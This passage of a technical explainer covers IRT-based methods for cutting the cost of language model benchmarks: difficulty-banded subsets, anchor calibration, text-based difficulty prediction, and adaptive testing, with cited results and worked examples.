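| Bands of difficulty | 1.43 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Clusters with similar past results | 2.51 | 2.12 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Clusters with similar fitted parameters | 2.47 | 2.07 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Only the difficulty bands beat random questions with a plain mean, which had errors of 1.79 and 0.69. The bands use the old results only for a rough order of difficulty, which probably goes out of date more slowly than the rest of those results.

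She and Lin tested this by rebuilding the bands from ever shorter periods ending on day 28, down to 14 runs from that single day. With 200 questions, the error was 1.41 points using one day of runs and 1.40 using all four weeks. They suspect this is because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. The study therefore shows that a set can keep working through a few weeks of ordinary updates, but provides little evidence about whether it would still work after a large jump in ability.

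In a harder test on other agents, She and Lin applied the same questions and fitted parameters, unchanged, to 299 runs of five agent families with different tools, frameworks and model settings. With 200 selected questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions, and the set ranked the pooled runs better than random questions did at every size. It was less reliable within a single family. In one family with 51 runs, 200 selected questions gave a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random questions. Developers usually need to compare runs within one family, and these tend to have similar scores.

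The study also tried reusing old answers. If a question had almost always passed, or almost always failed, in the previous seven days, the evaluator recorded the usual result instead of running it. This did worse than random sampling. The error was 1.5 points when the evaluator ran 69% of the questions, compared with 0.9 for a random set of about the same size, and it rose to 7.4 when the evaluator ran only 20%. The loosest rule counts a question that passes 80% of the time as a certain pass, and the small errors this creates can add up instead of cancelling. The rankings were affected less, with a correlation of 0.90 even at the 20% level.

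She and Lin used the difficulty bands with sets of 100 to 400 questions. They advise refitting after any material change to the agent, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period, and running the full benchmark from time to time to measure the small set's error. They did not test how often a small set would miss a drop in quality before a release.

### Putting new prompts on the old scale

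An evaluator can update an ageing set by adding harder prompts and newer models, but a fresh fit shifts the scale. Suppose ten new models all have ability 3 on the old scale and five of them pass a new prompt. The prompt's difficulty is then 3. If the evaluator fits only the new models and sets their mean ability to 0, the same prompt gets a difficulty of 0, which can't be compared with the old prompts' difficulties.

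Fixed parameter calibration avoids this by keeping the parameters of some old prompts, called anchors, unchanged. Educational testers have long used it, and Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied it to language models:

1. Fit a 2PL with several abilities to a first benchmark, using the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Cluster the prompts by their fitted parameters and keep the most typical prompt of each cluster as an anchor.
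3. When a new benchmark appears, fit the parameters of its prompts while holding those of the existing anchors fixed.
4. Choose anchors from the new benchmark in the same way, and fix their parameters too.
5. Run a new model on all the anchors, estimate its abilities, and use them to predict its full scores.

They tested this on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks with 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. They added the benchmarks or subjects one at a time, in random order. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 points on average, and the error did not build up as they added more. Refitting all the parameters at every step took more computation and changed the scale each time, but was no more accurate.

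The advantage over random prompts was smaller for rankings. On the leaderboard, 25 anchors per benchmark gave a Spearman correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.82 for random prompts. With 200, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96. On MMLU, random prompts did as well as anchors with 25 or more prompts per subject. Choosing the most discriminative prompts as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing them by clustering. Leaderboard results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100.

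These tests show that an evaluator can add new benchmarks to an old scale, but not that the scale holds for stronger models, because the benchmarks were added in random order and the models were not added in order of release. Leaked anchors would be a particular problem. Suppose there are 20 anchors, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and a new model of ability 0 has memorised four of them. It passes those four and half of the other 16, for a total of 12, so its estimated ability is ln(12/8), or 0.41. If the evaluator uses models like this to calibrate new prompts, those prompts will look 0.41 harder than they are. Comparing the new models' answers on each anchor with the predictions would reveal the worst cases.

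According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), anchors don't have to behave identically in every period for a comparison to be valid, and expecting them to is unrealistic. The paper's method fits each period's data once and combines the new estimates with those from earlier periods, so the computation needed for an update depends on the amount of new data.

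Another way to connect two fits is to use models that appear in both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* does this to fit large benchmarks in parts of at least 100 prompts each. Because the same models answered every part, their abilities should have the same mean and standard deviation in each fit. Suppose they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one fit, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 in another. The conversion from the second scale to the first is

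θ′ = Aθ + B, b′ = Ab + B, a′ = a / A

with A = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and B = 0 − 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.625. A prompt with b = 0.9 and a = 2 becomes one with b = 0.5 and a = 1.6, and all the predicted probabilities stay the same. An evaluator could use the same conversion for an old and a new fit if enough models took both tests.

Adding a constant to the old results can give wrong estimates. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares two versions of Time Horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Time Horizon estimates the length of task a system can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. For the seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With so few systems, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6.

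### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibration still requires many models to answer each new prompt. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, replace most of those answers with a prediction. A text encoder turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and a second program predicts the prompt's difficulty from that list. They fit this program directly to the response matrix, choosing the settings that make the models' passes and fails most probable. The program can then estimate the difficulty of a new prompt that no model has answered.

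Their data covered 172 models, 22 datasets and 217,268 questions. They report that predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties fitted in the usual way. They used the Rasch model because the 2PL and three-parameter models did no better on held-out answers, probably because there were too few models. When each model had a single ability across all 22 datasets, a randomly chosen pass had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail 83% of the time. Using a separate ability for each dataset raised this to 87%. Much of this accuracy came from knowing which questions were hard, so it is only weak evidence that the method separates models well.

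The same predictor can guide a question generator. Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty and rewarded it according to how close the predicted difficulty came to the request. When a new model is stronger or weaker than all the reference models, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also generates prompts near that model's level and places them on the existing Rasch scale.

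Predicted difficulties should be good enough for sorting new prompts into bands. They are riskier for measuring stronger models, because the predictor learned what was hard for older ones. A kind of problem that every model failed in 2024 may be easy now. The generator can also get a high reward by finding questions whose difficulty the predictor overestimates. Running a few current models on a sample of the new prompts would catch both problems. The Rasch version predicts only difficulty, so it can't identify the prompts that best distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

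### Choosing prompts while the model answers

Adaptive testing replaces the fixed set with a separate set for each model. It needs fitted parameters for all the prompts and works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the new model's ability, usually 0, the average of the existing models.
2. Compute the Fisher information of every unused prompt at that ability.
3. Run the most informative prompt and mark the answer.
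4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.
6. If the goal is the full score, estimate it from the final ability with p-IRT.

Suppose a benchmark has prompts with a = 2 at every difficulty, and the evaluator assumes beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new model passes the first two prompts and fails the third.

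| Prompt | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.52 | pass | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.91 | fail | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Adaptive testing gives a harder prompt after a pass and an easier one after a fail, so a very strong model would quickly reach the hard prompts. If its ability is 3, then 25 prompts of difficulty 3 would give a standard error of about 0.2, compared with 2.0 for the fixed set at the start of this section. But adaptive testing can only choose from the prompts in the benchmark. If the hardest prompt had difficulty 1, its information for this model would be only 0.07.

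HELM, Stanford's framework for evaluating language models, now includes adaptive testing with the Rasch model. In a blog post on the release, Truong and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out when fitting the question difficulties. On Civil Comments, a dataset about toxic comments, the adaptive estimates came much closer to the ability estimated from the full dataset than estimates from random questions did. The test covered only one model and one dataset, and they calculated the full-dataset ability with the same fitted difficulties.

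### How adaptive tests compare with fixed sets

Spagliardi and colleagues compared the methods more broadly on their six safety benchmarks. They tested adaptive selection against fixed sets of the prompts with the highest total Fisher information, and against the fixed sets they built one prompt at a time by marginal Fisher information. The table gives each method's average Spearman correlation with the full ranking of ten held-out models. The number of prompts for each benchmark is the smallest at which adaptive selection reached 0.90, which slightly favours that method.

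| Benchmark | Prompts used | Adaptive | Marginal information | Total information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
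| SafetyBench | more than 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

A fixed set built by marginal information came within 0.05 of adaptive testing on all six benchmarks. Both methods beat or roughly matched random prompts on four of them. On HarmBench, random prompts were slightly better. On SafetyBench, random prompts reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, but adaptive testing never did. Adaptive testing led there only with very small sets, reaching about 0.71 with 19 prompts, compared with 0.46 for random prompts. In tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, adaptive testing also did best with small sets of about ten prompts.

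Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to gain most where discrimination varies most between prompts. That explains its success on AIR-Bench but not its weaker result on SafetyBench, which has almost the same variation. A more likely cause of the weaker result is the small number of models. SafetyBench had results from only 29, and the researchers set aside ten for testing. They then fitted two parameters for each of thousands of prompts, using only 19 answers per prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that fits from so few models can give unreliable parameters, and an adaptive test uses those parameters at every step. The biology part of WMDP also had 29 models, and adaptive testing beat random prompts there by just 0.04.

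*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested adaptive prompt selection on models during training. It fitted a separate 2PL for each of six benchmarks, using 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and excluding the six test models and their relatives. It then evaluated 61 to 94 checkpoints of each test model. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, the most informative prompts changed from very easy to very hard as ability rose, so no fixed set of the most discriminative prompts could suit the whole run.

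The comparison covers three scores: the pass rate on random prompts, an ability estimate from random prompts, and an ability estimate from adaptively chosen prompts. The rank gap is the average difference between a checkpoint's rank on the small set and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation measures how much the training curve jumps from one checkpoint to the next. Lower values are better for both the rank gap and fluctuation.

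| Method | Rank gap, 10 prompts | Rank gap, 100 | Rank gap, 500 | Fluctuation, 10 prompts | Fluctuation, 100 | Fluctuation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, pass rate | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in the rank gap came from using estimated ability instead of the pass rate. Choosing prompts adaptively made almost no further difference to the gap with 500 prompts, but it was the main reason the training curves were smoother. The study did not try to estimate full-benchmark scores, so these measures don't show how well the method recovers them.

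During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its pass rate on 500 random HellaSwag prompts stopped rising, but its ability on 500 adaptive prompts continued to improve. The benchmark still had prompts that could measure progress, but random sampling mixed them with many that the model already passed. OLMo1-7B needed about 20 prompts early in training and more than 80 midway to keep the standard error below the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

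The production agent gave the clearest evidence on full scores. She and Lin compared the two fixed approaches below with adaptive tests based on one ability and on several. The figures are average errors, in points, on the later runs.

| Questions | Random | Bands of difficulty, gp-IRT | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
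| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With one ability and 50 questions, adaptive testing was worse than random sampling. Its questions cluster at one level of difficulty, so the Rasch model has to predict nearly all the easy and hard ones. The version with several abilities chooses the question with the highest value of

p(1 − p) × αᵀI⁻¹α

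where α lists how much the question depends on each ability and I is a table of the information collected so far. Suppose the answers have given an information of 10 about one ability and 1 about another. For two questions with p = 0.5 and a weight of 1 on a single ability, the value is 0.025 for a question on the well-measured ability and 0.25 for one on the other. The test therefore moves to the skill it knows least about. This version beat all the fixed sets from 75 questions upwards. At 50, clusters of past results with gp-IRT matched it, with an error of 2.77.

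### What adaptive testing costs

She and Lin still chose a fixed set for daily use, because their evaluation system runs questions in parallel and an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. If an agent needs ten minutes per task, 100 tasks take ten minutes in parallel on enough machines, but almost 17 hours one at a time. Choosing ten prompts at a time would cut that to 100 minutes, although the choices within each batch couldn't use the answers from that batch. The delay matters much less for short questions.

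Adaptive tests also give different prompts to different models. As Ling and colleagues note, this makes results harder to compare and reproduce, so evaluators need to keep a complete record of each test. When two models answer the same prompts, errors from the prompts and from their fitted difficulties mostly cancel out of the comparison, but with different prompts they don't. For example, if the fitted difficulties of the hardest prompts are all 0.5 too high, a strong model given only those prompts gets an ability estimate 0.5 too high. A weaker model given easier prompts is unaffected, so the gap between them looks too large. Developers also can no longer check which questions a new version fails that the old one passed.

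Relying on fitted parameters is most problematic for new, strong models. An adaptive test gives them the hardest prompts, whose parameters depend on the few models that passed them. Among these, it selects the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination, which are often overestimates. Mislabelled prompts seem to be less of a problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found an average of 0.01 known wrong labels in 100 adaptively chosen MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in 100 random ones, because wrong labels usually produce low discrimination. But this protection requires enough strong models in the fit to reveal the error. If every existing model failed a prompt, the fit can't show whether the prompt is very hard or has a wrong answer key.

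Adaptive tests need regular recalibration as much as fixed sets do. A compromise is to give every model the same 50 prompts, drawn at random from different difficulty bands, and choose the rest adaptively. The shared prompts let evaluators compare model versions directly and check whether the fitted parameters still predict what new models do.
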